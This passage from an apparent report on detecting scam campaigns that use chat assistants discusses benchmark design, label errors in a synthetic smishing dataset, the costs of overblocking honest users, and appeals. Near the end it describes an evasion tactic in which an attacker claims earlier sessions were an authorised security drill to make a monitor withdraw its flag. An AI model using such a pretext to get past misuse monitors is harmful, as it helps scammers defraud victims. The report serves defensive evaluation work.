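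Separate results for each group and language need far more data. Confirming a false-positive rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest accounts, so five groups in ten languages would need 150,000. A practical test could compare detectors on a few hundred difficult cases per group, then measure the overall rate on ordinary traffic. A provider could measure that rate without affecting anyone by recording the detector's flags but taking no action on them, and having people check a random sample.

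Labels also need checking. In *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (Lochstampfor and Roy, 2026), one model played a scammer and another played an elderly victim in 3,201 conversations. A simple program labelled how each conversation ended, and an audit found that 49.8% of the labels were wrong. For example, when a victim said she didn't have her credit card with her, the program counted this as agreement to pay. An improved program corrected the labels, but people checked only 28 conversations.

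Their dataset is entirely in English. It contains no honest conversations, so researchers can't use it to measure how often a detector would accuse an innocent person. It records the messages between scammer and victim, but a test for chat assistants needs the requests a scammer would make to the assistant while writing those messages, including requests where he pastes in only the last two lines of the conversation.

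Each campaign should count once, however many accounts it uses. Otherwise, a detector that finds 500 nearly identical accounts from one scam compound would look better than one that finds 50 different scams. All variations of a script should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set, which FragBench's design doesn't ensure.

A test could run the same campaign from one account, from several linked accounts, and from fresh accounts with no visible connection. The difference in recall would show how much a detector relies on links between accounts. The test must also give some honest users fresh accounts, because otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by flagging every new account.

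Researchers could report time to detection as the share of campaigns the provider stopped before the assistant had helped with a total of 1, 10 and 100 messages across a campaign's accounts.

### Choosing a response by the harm of a mistake

The benchmarks count flags but don't measure what happens to honest users after a flag. Overblocking means refusing or restricting honest users because their requests resemble misuse. It can delay them by a few seconds or take away their livelihood.

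| Response | What a mistake costs an honest user | What the right decision costs a scammer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about the purpose | A few seconds and some annoyance | Little, unless his answer contradicts later requests |
| Declining one request | One piece of help | One message, which he may get elsewhere |
| Limiting the account | Slower or narrower service for a while | Speed, which matters most when he writes to dozens of people |
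| Human review | Privacy, because a stranger reads the chats | Nothing until the reviewer decides |
| Banning | The whole service, and perhaps paid work | An account, which he may be able to replace |

A provider can compare these responses with some simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the harm that a response prevents when it is, and C the harm the response does when it isn't. The response does more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

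p > C / (B + C)

If a wrongful ban does as much harm as a justified one prevents, the provider should be more than 50% sure before banning anyone. Neither detector from the start of this section meets that standard, since their flags are right about 0.7% and 43% of the time. If questioning an honest user does a thousandth as much harm as questioning an attacker prevents, the provider only has to be more than 0.1% sure, and both detectors meet that standard.

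B includes only the harm that a ban prevents. A romance scam can take someone's life savings, but a ban may prevent very little of that harm if the operator returns on another account. B may then be too small to justify a ban on weak evidence, since the honest translator loses her account even if the scam continues.

The time spent acting on flags also depends on how many there are. If 10,000 honest users each spend five seconds on a question, they lose about 14 hours in total. Reviewing each of their accounts for 15 minutes would take 2,500 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. At the lower false-positive rate, reviewing all 175 flagged accounts would take about 44 hours.

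Several checks in a row can reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose the first check flags 75 real campaigns and 10,000 honest users, and a second check keeps 90% of the campaigns and 1% of the honest users flagged. About 68 campaigns and 100 honest users remain. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. The same translator may well fool another model reading the same chats. Asking the user a question or searching for the supposed law firm adds new evidence.

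It is reasonable to decline a single request that is harmful whoever makes it, such as one for a forged passport. Temporary limits suit an account whose activity looks suspicious but may have an innocent explanation. For instance, a provider could restrict how many conversations the account can handle at once while leaving ordinary writing help available.

A human should review the case before any ban, unless the delay would put someone in immediate danger. The reviewer should look for evidence against the flag as well as for it.

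People also need a way to appeal, and they need to know what they are accused of to do it effectively. The provider could tell the translator that her account appeared to write romantic messages under several identities, without revealing how its detector works. She could then explain her job. A different reviewer should decide the appeal, and a freelancer who depends on the service should keep at least limited access while she waits.

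A reviewer can't decide an appeal on the user's word alone. In some CSTM-Bench scenarios, the attacker adds a final session claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised security drill, and a monitor that then withdraws its flag gets no credit for detecting the attack. The reviewer should look for evidence outside the chat, such as a translation contract or a publisher's letter. Some honest users won't have any. A dating-app user, for example, can't easily prove that his affection is real, so a provider should need stronger evidence before banning him.

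Providers could publish how many bans they reverse and how long appeals take. The number of reversals would give outsiders some idea of how often a provider bans honest people, but it would probably be an underestimate, because many of those people will switch to another assistant without appealing.
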